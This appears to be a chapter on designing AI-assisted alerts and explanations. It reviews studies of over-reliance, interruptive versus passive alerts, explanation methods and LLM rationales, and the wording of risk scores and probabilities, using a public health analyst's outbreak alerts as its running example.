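In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. Participants answered, saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and answered again. They then saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence and gave a final answer. The researchers deliberately used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images, and it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

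| | Before AI | After heatmap and diagnosis | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |

The gain from correct advice was statistically significant, but the loss from wrong advice was not. Students lost more than qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong (9.6 points compared with 4.3), and they changed their minds more often after seeing its diagnosis. They could not always have spotted its errors from its stated confidence, which was 99.3% in one case where it missed an abnormality.

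Without help, participants were more accurate on the images the AI got wrong than on those it got right. A second reader is most useful when its mistakes fall on cases the first reader finds easy, which may have been true here. But participants' accuracy before the AI's help was close to what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Many also viewed the images on their phones, so these figures are weak evidence about work at a hospital screen.

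*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) reports a study on detecting collapsed lungs, which doctors can miss on an X-ray when the collapse is small. In April 2026, 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments each read 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The doctors first said whether they saw one. They then saw the output of a commercial AI system and said whether they would order a CT scan, a more detailed image that can show whether the lung has collapsed.

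Doctors initially answered "no" in 339 readings of the five subtle cases. After the AI marked the collapsed lung, they ordered a scan in 211 of these readings (62%) and dismissed the correct alert in the other 128. Having just said that nothing was there may have made them more likely to dismiss the alert, but the study had no comparison group that saw the alert first.

The researchers had expected AI to reduce scanning, but the share of readings that led to a scan order rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, mostly for patients who did have a collapsed lung. Part of this increase arose because doctors who answered "yes, there is a collapsed lung" at the first step were counted as not ordering a scan, although they had not been asked about one. About 30% of the paired answers contradicted each other. Without those pairs, the share rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%. The increase for healthy patients disappeared,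 but the increase for subtle cases was still 18.6 percentage points.

The result supports using a second reader to catch missed cases. But every AI output in the study was correct, so the study couldn't measure how many healthy patients would get a scan after a false alarm, or how many doctors would drop a correct diagnosis because the AI had marked nothing.

### Interruptive and passive alerts

An interruptive alert stops a person's work until they answer it, while a passive alert appears on the screen and lets them keep working. Passive alerts are easy to ignore, and a trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee measured this effect.

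*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared an interruptive alert with a passive one in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. When a patient checked in, software used the medical record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the system randomly chose which alert to use. The interruptive alert opened a window on the clinician's screen. The passive alert put the words "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel, and the clinician could hover over them to open the same window.

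| | Interruptive (289 visits) | Passive (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

Clinicians were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment after an interruption. (The paper's "18-fold" figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between rates when one of them is high.) But the window also made it easy to choose an assessment without following through. Clinicians documented only 52% of the assessments they chose after an interruptive alert, compared with 11 of the 12 they chose after a passive one.

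In the same clinics a year earlier, without any alert, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The passive alert therefore did no better than no alert, and perhaps worse, possibly because the system randomised visits and not clinicians. Someone who had seen the window for some patients might have assumed that patients without it were safe. The comparison with the earlier year wasn't randomised, so this is only a guess.

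The trial measured decisions to screen and was far too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts or deaths. No patient in either group had a recorded attempt within 30 days, although the average estimated risk of about 3.4% would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed some attempts. If the true risk was much lower, each interruption was worth less than the model's estimates suggested.

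Interruptions were also rare. The 71 clinicians saw 289 of them in six months, or about four each. People who see several an hour may respond much less often because of alert fatigue.

### Alerts that block an action

A hard stop goes further than an interruption and prevents the person from continuing. In 2010 Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. The alert discouraged doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.

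The researchers halted the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, calls these delays clinically important. According to *Planning for the Unexpected and Unintended Effects of mHealth Interventions*, the delays happened because doctors did not prescribe the drugs after seeing the alert. The two drugs do interact, but the software could not compare that danger with the danger of leaving a particular patient untreated.

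The trial is not typical of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing, and most of the alerts in them were interruptive. A doctor can still go ahead after an ordinary interruption, so a wrong alert delays her a few seconds and annoys her. A hard stop prevents her from going ahead, so a wrong one can harm the patient. An agency would run the same risk if its software held every outbreak warning until a second person approved it, and that person was on leave.

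### When an interruption is worth its cost

An interruption has a cost even when the alert is right. The benefit comes only from the extra responses it produces, since some people would have responded to a passive alert anyway. Call the response rates with an interruptive and a passive alert rᵢ and rₚ, and the cost of the interruption k. With p for the alert's probability of being real, V for the value of a catch and c for the cost of a false alarm, as before, the interruption is worthwhile if

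(rᵢ − rₚ) × (p × V − (1 − p) × c) > k

Suppose the analyst has time for more checks, a catch is worth 30 of them, and interrupting her raises her response rate by 38 points, the increase seen at Vanderbilt. For a strong alert, which is real 38% of the time, the left side is about 4 checks. For a weak one, which is real 7% of the time, it is about 0.45. If each interruption takes 10 minutes of her time, including the time to find her place again, k is half a check. So the agency should interrupt her for strong alerts and leave weak ones in a list.

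However, even if the agency interrupted her only for the strong alerts, the sixteen interruptions a day would take as much time as eight checks. Its figures arrive overnight, so it could instead show her all sixteen alerts in one list when she starts work, without losing anything as long as she opens the list. Once the list has enough checks to fill her day, interrupting her only changes which checks she does, not how many.

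The formula favours interruption when people would otherwise overlook the alert and when waiting makes the problem worse. Both conditions applied to the Vanderbilt clinicians, since a patient at risk might leave before anyone noticed the words in the panel. Usually neither applies to a salmonella cluster that the analyst will see at nine the next morning. But if a laboratory reports a case of botulism at noon, it makes sense to interrupt her.

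The person also has to be able to act when the alert arrives. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of advice on high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. Their most common reasons included plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These overrides had more to do with the advice coming too early than with doctors rejecting it. When doctors accepted the alert's pre-filled order, they went on to sign it only about a third of the time.

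An interruptive alert should therefore let the person postpone it until the missing information is available. At the agency, the analyst could postpone an alert about Tuesday's admissions until Wednesday's laboratory results arrive, provided a day's delay would do little harm.

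## Explaining an alert so that its errors can be found

The analyst has to find out whether Tuesday's alert is wrong, whether she opens it at once or waits for the laboratory results. Designers often attach an explanation to help. This is easy with her present software because the calculation (66 − 40) / 8 explains the score completely. Many newer systems combine dozens of inputs in ways that nobody can follow on paper, so the designer needs a separate method to produce the explanation.

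### Five ways to explain one alert

Suppose a new version of the agency's software also uses patients' ages. It too gives the county a score of 3.25, above the alert threshold of 3. The designer could explain the alert in any of these ways.

| Explanation | What the analyst sees | What it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors | "Admissions +2.25, patients' ages +0.5" | The scores the software gives when typical values replace the county's own |
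| Highlighted region | A graph with Monday and Tuesday shaded | How strongly each part of the graph affects the score |
| Similar past cases | "Three of the five most similar alerts were recording changes" | A measure of similarity, and records of how earlier alerts turned out |
| Smallest change | "No alert with 63 admissions instead of 66" | A search for the nearest case that scores below 3 |
| Written rationale | "The rise among older patients is consistent with early influenza" | A language model's prediction of suitable text |

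SHAP, a common way to calculate contributing factors, adapts a formula for dividing winnings fairly among the players of a game. Suppose the score is 0.5 with typical admissions and ages, 2.5 with Tuesday's admissions and typical ages, 0.75 with typical admissions and Tuesday's ages, and 3.25 with Tuesday's admissions and ages. Adding Tuesday's admissions first raises the score by 2.0 (from 0.5 to 2.5). Adding them second raises it by 2.5 (from 0.75 to 3.25). SHAP takes the average, 2.25. The same steps give 0.5 for ages, and the two contributions add up to 2.75, the whole difference between 0.5 and 3.25.

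These figures describe the software rather than the county. They would be the same if the hospital had only changed its forms, so the explanation can be accurate even when the alert is false. The explanation is better at exposing errors where the score depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which hospitals sent their files.

Highlighting shows which parts of a graph or an X-ray contributed most to an alert, as SHAP does for a list of inputs. The shading might lead the analyst to notice that admissions jumped on Monday and then stayed level, but she has to work out for herself that this looks more like the effect of a new form than of a spreading virus.

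Unlike other explanations, similar past cases show what happened after earlier alerts. If three of the five closest matches turned out to be changes in recording, she knows to phone the hospital first. The method depends on accurate records of those outcomes, and cases the software rates as similar may differ in the respect that matters.

Researchers use the term "counterfactual" for the smallest change that would cancel an alert. Here, the analyst can learn from it that the county only just passed the threshold, but not what caused the admissions. Counterfactuals can also misrepresent how the software works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that many methods that use only a system's inputs and outputs produce misleading counterfactuals, because they do not reliably identify which inputs affect the output.

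### Why a plausible rationale may not be the real reason

A language model can write a rationale in two ways. The designer can give it the SHAP figures to put into a sentence, which the analyst can then compare with the figures. Or the model can make the recommendation itself and also give the reason for it.

In the second arrangement, the model produces both the recommendation and the reason by the same process of predicting likely text. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such rationales as plausible narratives that fit the model's output, not as insight into how the model produced it. A model that recommended treating Tuesday's figures as an outbreak could write fluently about influenza in older patients even if the patients' ages had no effect on its recommendation. It could probably write just as fluently for the opposite recommendation.

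Such a rationale can still be useful if it contains something the analyst can check. For example, she can quickly confirm or refute "Positive influenza tests in this county doubled last week," and doing so is useful whether or not the claim played any part in the recommendation. A statement like "The pattern is consistent with early influenza" is too vague for her to look up.

### The cost of checking

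Two papers from 2023 judge an explanation mainly by whether it helps people check the AI's answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations rarely help people do better than the AI alone, because few let a person verify its answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy compared with doing the task unaided.

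Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in maze experiments with 731 people. Solving a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, a person can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the route.

The analyst can do a similar calculation. Suppose a full check takes her U minutes. She first spends k minutes on the explanation, which correctly settles a share g of her alerts, and then does a full check on the rest. Her average time per alert is k + (1 − g) × U, so the explanation saves time only if

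k < g × U

The table uses a full check of 20 minutes and invented values for the rest.

| What comes with the alert | Time to read it | Alerts it settles | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 0% | 20 minutes |
| Contributing factors | 2 minutes | 4% | 21.2 minutes |
| Laboratory results and the hospital's notices about its forms | 5 minutes | 50% | 15 minutes |

The laboratory results and notices save her a quarter of her time, even though they take longer to read than the contributing factors. The contributing factors make her slower, because she nearly always still has to do the full check.

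She would also average 15 minutes per alert if she spent five minutes reading a persuasive paragraph about each one and, because of it, accepted half of them without checking. An agency that measured only her speed couldn't tell these cases apart, so g has to count only the alerts she settles correctly.

Some experiments fit the argument well. In one part of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without inspection experience judged the quality of products with an AI's help. Those who saw only its score overruled 65.8% of its wrong predictions, and those who also saw an explanatory heatmap overruled 79.1%. The heatmap group also followed slightly more of its accurate predictions (95.2% compared with 92.9%), so they hadn't just become more sceptical. The heatmaps showed people where to look, and checking one marked spot for a defect is much quicker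 than searching the whole product.

Other explanations have given people little to check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports that participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with a list of contributing factors, and 70.9% when the system showed the outcome it predicted for each choice. People can't check a predicted outcome before they decide.

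This reasoning risks being circular, however, because whenever an explanation helps, one can say afterwards that it must have made checking easier. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the difficulty of the task. But anyone can see the right answer to a maze, whereas an analyst may spend an hour on an alert and still be unsure.

### Explanations that didn't protect people

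In an influential 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had participants judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

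In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a biased AI. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps used to explain these models' diagnoses highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, so a clinician who studied them might notice that something was wrong.

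Few clinicians seem to have used the explanations to find the model's errors. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but a busy clinician may take it only as confirmation that something in the image did.

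Later experiments tried written rationales. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and three other groups also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale.

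The rationales made no significant difference to accuracy. But Marusich and colleagues found evidence that the rationales led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, even though participants learned the correct answer after every case. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the more persuasive rationales made it harder to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Some arithmetic shows why more agreement can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose a rationale makes people d percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong, on a question with two possible answers. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, people gain a × d points on those and lose (1 − a) × d points on the others, so their accuracy changes by

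d × (2a − 1)

If d is 5 percentage points and the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by 2 points, which most experiments are too small to detect. The analyst's alerts are right only 15% of the time. If a rationale made her 5 points more likely to confirm each one, her accuracy would fall by 3.5 points.

A field experiment compared AI recommendations with and without a rationale. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had to screen 48 entries to a global health competition. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, recommended passing or rejecting each entry, and 228 screeners made the decisions. Some screeners had no AI, some saw only the recommendation, and some also saw the model's written reasons.

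As the earlier report on the experiment describes, written reasons made no difference to whether screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, which they could verify from the application. On subjective criteria, which called for an opinion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were as susceptible as the others. This roughly fits the argument about the effort of checking, since nobody can look up whether an idea is promising, and screeners rely on a confident paragraph instead.

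Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) also report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that written reasons did not improve quality further. They found signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. Quality is hard to measure here because nobody knows yet which ventures will succeed.

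When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, especially when they saw written reasons. That might mean that closer reading exposes errors, or that people who already disagreed went looking for support.

### Transparency, trust and responsibility

Explanations could increase over-reliance by making a system seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this by asking 200 people whether each of 12 used cars would sell for more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind the AI's answer.

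The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right about only half of the cars. On average, participants gave up 1.0 right answers because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice, so they would have done slightly better without the AI.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how transparency relates to giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Their estimate has three parts:

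−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust in the AI's competence) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

On balance, people who found the AI more transparent did worse at resisting wrong advice. They also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible, and both views were associated with following more of its errors. These associations outweighed the negative term, which fits the usual hope that people who understand a system catch more of its errors.

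The researchers randomised only whether people saw the chart. The rest of the chain is associations between answers people gave after the task, and someone who has just followed an AI twelve times may call it competent to justify having followed it. In the direct comparison, seeing the chart had a correlation of only 0.105 with giving up right answers, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The study's account of how explanations might backfire is believable, but the study doesn't establish that these ones did.

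If the account is right, the agency should not present an explanation as a sign of quality. Matschak and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement first, stating the known limits of the explanation, and asking people to justify any change of mind after seeing the AI's answer. They didn't test these measures.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All of these explanations justify a conclusion the software has already reached. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that software instead help people test the possibilities they are considering. He called this evaluative AI. The software gives evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one.

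For Tuesday's alert, the analyst might see this.

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| More people are ill | 66 admissions, when about 40 are normal | No rise in positive laboratory tests |
| The hospital changed how it counts | The whole rise is at one hospital and began on Monday | No notice of a change on file |
| The hospital is clearing a backlog | Few admissions reported on Sunday | Reports arrived on time last week |

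The table makes the missing laboratory evidence hard to overlook, and one phone call could settle the second row. A rationale for "outbreak" might have left out both. But the table helps only if it includes the true cause. If the designer never thought of changes in recording, the analyst would see a careful comparison of the wrong possibilities. The table also takes longer to read than a recommendation, which matters when she has 58 alerts.

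*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies this form of explanation to security alerts. The software learns which kinds of information, such as packet counts or the contents of messages, have helped in earlier investigations. It learned from simulated analysts because real records of analysts' work are scarce. For each new alert, it selects the most relevant kinds of information and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, calculated with SHAP, without recommending an answer.

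Thirteen people tested it, and only one had used an intrusion detection system. Each classified 12 alerts by type of attack, four in each condition. They could compare each figure with its typical values in past data.

| Condition | Correct | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the information ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to change it | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

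People were faster and more accurate with the selected information, as we would expect if it made alerts easier to check. But the percentages come from only 52 answers per condition, of which 34 were right with all the information and 45 with the selection. Seven of the 11 extra right answers came from one kind of case, false alarms that were hard for the software to classify. None of the 13 people classified these correctly with all the information, and 7 did with the selection. Each person saw only one such case per condition, so much of the improvement depends on how people read two alerts.

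The study also doesn't test Miller's idea directly, because no group received a recommendation to compare evaluative AI with. Participants who saw all the information also rated the AI's explanations, so they seem to have had the same kind of evidence as the others. The gain therefore probably came from showing people less, not from withholding a recommendation. A reader can also treat the evidence as a recommendation by picking the answer with the longest bar in its favour.

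Giving people control over the selection removed the benefit. Singh and colleagues note that this condition always came last, when people may have been tired, and that beginners may not know what to add. In the difficult cases, the full and the selected information sometimes supported different answers, and participants had no good way to choose between them.

### What working analysts do with explanations

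Experienced analysts may treat an explanation as a place to start looking. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use a tool that predicts which serious sexual offences the same person committed. For a given offence, the tool lists the 20 crimes most likely to be linked to it, each with a probability. Coloured cells show how much each of five factors, including distance, time and similarity of the offender's methods, contributed to that probability.

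The researchers tracked the analysts' eyes and mouse clicks over 16 sessions with real cases. The analysts looked most often at the case number, which they needed to find the full record in other databases. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of method, the two factors they knew best from their own work. They kept studying these two columns for crimes far down the list, after they had stopped looking at the probabilities.

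The analysts could also open a table of what the offender did in each crime, which didn't depend on the AI's predictions. They opened it 279 times in total, nearly always to compare a single crime with the original one. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened it at least ten times. But habits differed a great deal, which an average would have hidden. One analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions, for less than 20 seconds.

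The most telling evidence came by accident, when one chart in the tool displayed wrong data and the analysts noticed. The error was easy to find because they had other records of the same crimes and knew roughly what the chart should look like. Woodhams and colleagues had to discard their results on that chart. The study shows that these analysts, who knew that researchers were watching, checked the AI's suggestions. It doesn't show that the checking improved their decisions, because Woodhams and colleagues don't report whether the analysts linked the right crimes.

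*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four formats for explaining an AI's recommendations about security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four per format. In the counterfactual format, they could often move a slider to see how a change in the alert would affect the recommendation. The combined format showed a confidence bar with a written rationale that people could open beneath it.

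| Format | Correct | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals took the most effort, but people were significantly more accurate with them than with a rationale or a confidence display alone. The difference between counterfactuals and the combined format could be due to chance. One participant praised counterfactuals as a way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own.

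Nobody in the experiment worked without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the formats is better than a bare recommendation. Rajhans also doesn't separate the cases where the AI was wrong. If it was usually right, the most accurate format could simply be the one that persuaded people most. The combined format did produce the highest trust scores, but these came from a questionnaire and don't show whether people trusted the right recommendations. (Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the resulting design advice as preliminary.)

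Written rationales were the quickest to use, but the less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically, while several practitioners were more hesitant to trust them. Yet the paper recommends written rationales as the main format for junior analysts, with counterfactuals available if they want more detail. Its results are a reason to do the opposite, or at least to make sure that a junior analyst's rationale contains facts she can look up.

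## Alerts for readers without technical training

If an analyst misreads the number at the top of the alert, the rationale won't help her, even if it is full of facts she can look up. To read the number properly, she needs to know about her subject, statistics and AI. Her subject is epidemiology, so she knows how respiratory illness spreads and how hospitals count patients. She needs statistics to work out how likely an alert is to be real when real problems are rare. The knowledge of AI she needs is mostly practical: which data the software uses, what its score measures and where it tends to fail.

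People can be expert in one of these and weak in the others. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 people gave it, and 27 said 95%. Those 27 knew plenty of medicine, but they had apparently mistaken the false-alarm rate for the share of positive results that are false.

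Readers who are experts in their own field may still lack the knowledge of AI they need to understand a tool's controls. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines passages in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria, then suggests a diagnosis. Clinicians can move a slider from "lenient" to "strict", which raises the probability the software requires before it underlines a passage. Moving the slider can change the suggested diagnosis even though nothing about the child has changed. Some clinicians found the slider confusing, although nearly all thought the tool as a whole was quick to learn.

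The analyst would probably answer Casscells's question correctly, because epidemiology courses teach it. But she may not connect it with her alerts, since her screen shows no base rate or false-alarm rate.

### What "risk score 85" could mean

Suppose the agency's software supplier decides that 3.25 looks too technical. It multiplies each score by 20, adds 20, and limits the result to between 0 and 100. The threshold of 3 becomes 80, and Tuesday's message becomes "Respiratory admissions: risk score 85". The analyst could read this in at least four ways.

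| She takes 85 for | What she concludes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | There is an 85% chance of a real problem | The chance is about 7% |
| A rank among cases | 150 of the 1,000 series score at least as high | Fewer than 60 do |
| The software's accuracy | 85% of its alerts are right | About 15% are right |
| Severity | The outbreak is very serious | Admissions are 26 above normal, for an unknown reason |

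The scale stops at 100, so it is natural to read the score as a percentage. That reading makes the alert seem twelve times as likely to be real as it is, and she might warn the county without checking. Even among strong alerts, which all score 100, only 38% are real.

Some tools use ranks. The child-welfare scores in Allegheny County run from 1 to 20, and each score covers roughly a twentieth of cases. As with any ranked list, some cases will be at the top even when every case is harmless.

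"Accuracy" is ambiguous even when the supplier publishes it. Out of 1,000 series, the analyst's software raises 9 correct alerts and correctly raises no alert for 940.5, so the supplier could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Software that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate, because 990 of the series contain no problem.

The score does not measure severity, because it compares a county only with its own usual ups and downs. A large county that normally has 1,000 admissions, with a standard deviation of 80, would also score 85 if it had 260 extra patients. The same score can therefore mean 26 extra patients or 260.

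The analyst can't use epidemiology or statistics alone to tell which reading is right, so she has to ask the supplier how it calculates the score. If the number were labelled "probability", she would know what it is supposed to be, but it could still be wrong.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) showed how readily people accept probabilities that appear to come from an AI system. The researchers asked 259 Swedish doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 images of eardrums, first alone and then with such a probability for each diagnosis. One of the researchers had made the probabilities up. On 18 images, the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, and accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. On the other 3, a wrong diagnosis had the highest probability, and accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

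Nobody had told the participants how the system had performed in the past, so they couldn't know whether its probabilities were reliable. Their confidence in their answers on the 3 misleading images stayed the same. Knowing more about ears gave doctors with at least 11 years' experience no way to check the probabilities. They were still the most accurate group on those images, but their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did.

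### Counting past alerts

The agency can replace the 85 with a count from its own records: "Of 100 alerts like this, about 15 were real problems." This wording draws on research into natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that reflect the base rate. The analyst's software could say: "10 of 1,000 series have a real problem, and 9 of these trigger an alert. Of the other 990, about 50 also trigger one." She can then see that 9 of about 59 alerts are real. With percentages, she would have to combine each rate with the base rate before comparing them.

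In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. In the standard versions, the students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in 2017 and found a similar benefit but fewer correct answers, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help a lot, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

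The agency can avoid most of those mistakes by doing the calculation itself and printing the result. But the strongest evidence doesn't cover this case, because the experiments tested whether people could work out the answer, not whether they understood one they were given. For a single figure, "15 of 100" may be no better than "15%". In a 2011 randomised trial, Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz found that American adults understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better when these were shown as percentages than as frequencies.

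One advantage of a count is that its author must state what is being counted. In 2005 Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. The forecasters meant that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. "A 15% risk" is ambiguous in the same way, and the analyst might take it for the share of patients who are infected.

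The agency also has to decide which past alerts count as "like this". For Tuesday's alert, it should count only weak alerts, if it has enough records of them. Of those, 7 in 100 are real. If that figure comes from checking 100 alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 in 100.

Those records also have to come from a fair selection of alerts. If the analyst checks only the ones that look serious, the count will make the software seem better than it is. She can avoid this by checking a few alerts at random each week.

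### Words such as "likely"

A designer might write "possible outbreak" to avoid showing readers a numerical score. This is another way of making the score less precise, and readers also differ on which scores the phrase covers.

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, recounted that in 1951 his office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

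Britain's intelligence analysts now use a Probability Yardstick, which fixes a range for each term. "Highly unlikely" means about 10% to 20%, "unlikely" about 25% to 35%, and "realistic possibility" about 40% to just under 50%. The ranges have gaps between them to discourage arguments over a percentage point or two. An average alert, at 15%, would be "highly unlikely" to be real. The analyst's weak alerts, at 7%, fall in the gap below "highly unlikely", and her strong ones, at 38%, in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility".

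The wording of an alert can also influence whether an analyst checks it. Few people would spend 20 minutes checking something "highly unlikely", so an analyst who sees only that phrase might skip an alert with a 15% chance of being right. That alert is well worth checking if catching a real problem is worth the time of 30 checks.

A glossary doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers don't remember the definitions. For a 2014 paper, David Budescu and colleagues tested probability phrases from climate reports on people in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the reports' authors intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

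Visual displays may not convey probabilities better than words do. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues that compared the two in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the words, but they were inconsistent with every format.

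### What British officials wanted to know

Intelligence analysts, like the public health analyst who warns the county's health officer, must pass on conclusions that rest partly on AI to people who may know even less about AI than they do. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how analysts should do this. The researchers work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, and two British intelligence bodies commissioned the study.

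The researchers interviewed 30 analysts and other officials, alone or in groups. They then ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion of an invented crisis, with 16 senior officials. In a scenario about election security, the officials had to decide what to do about the output of a fictional AI classifier.

The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They thought its output was useful for starting an investigation or directing a search for more information, but not enough on its own to justify action when the stakes were high. They wanted other evidence that a person could interpret.

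The analyst's software calculated from the county's figures that respiratory admissions are unusually high, which is an event. It has no direct evidence that an influenza outbreak is the cause, so the officials' distinction between events and causes is sound in her case. But their preference doesn't prove that AI is always better at detecting events. The 16 participants knew that researchers were watching, and the exercise measured what they felt comfortable with rather than whether they made good decisions.

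The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Some asked how the developers had trained and tested the model. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The technically minded officials led the conversation, so the rest were left out of parts of it. Adding detail for one reader can therefore make it harder for another to join the discussion.

Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered presentation. Everyone gets an assessment that a non-technical reader can understand, and readers can ask for details of the system's performance and limitations, perhaps in an annex. They also suggest short expert briefings before important decisions, and a formal scheme for accrediting AI systems. They based the layered format on what participants asked for and did not compare it with an ordinary report.

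One part of their proposal would mislead the analyst. Specialists would condense a model's error rates and other measures into two figures, for accuracy and past consistency, and then into a single rating of "statistical confidence". But her alerts are right only 15% of the time, while the absence of an alert is right about 99.9% of the time. A rating of "high confidence" would greatly overstate how reliable an alert is, and "low confidence" would greatly understate how reliable the absence of one is.

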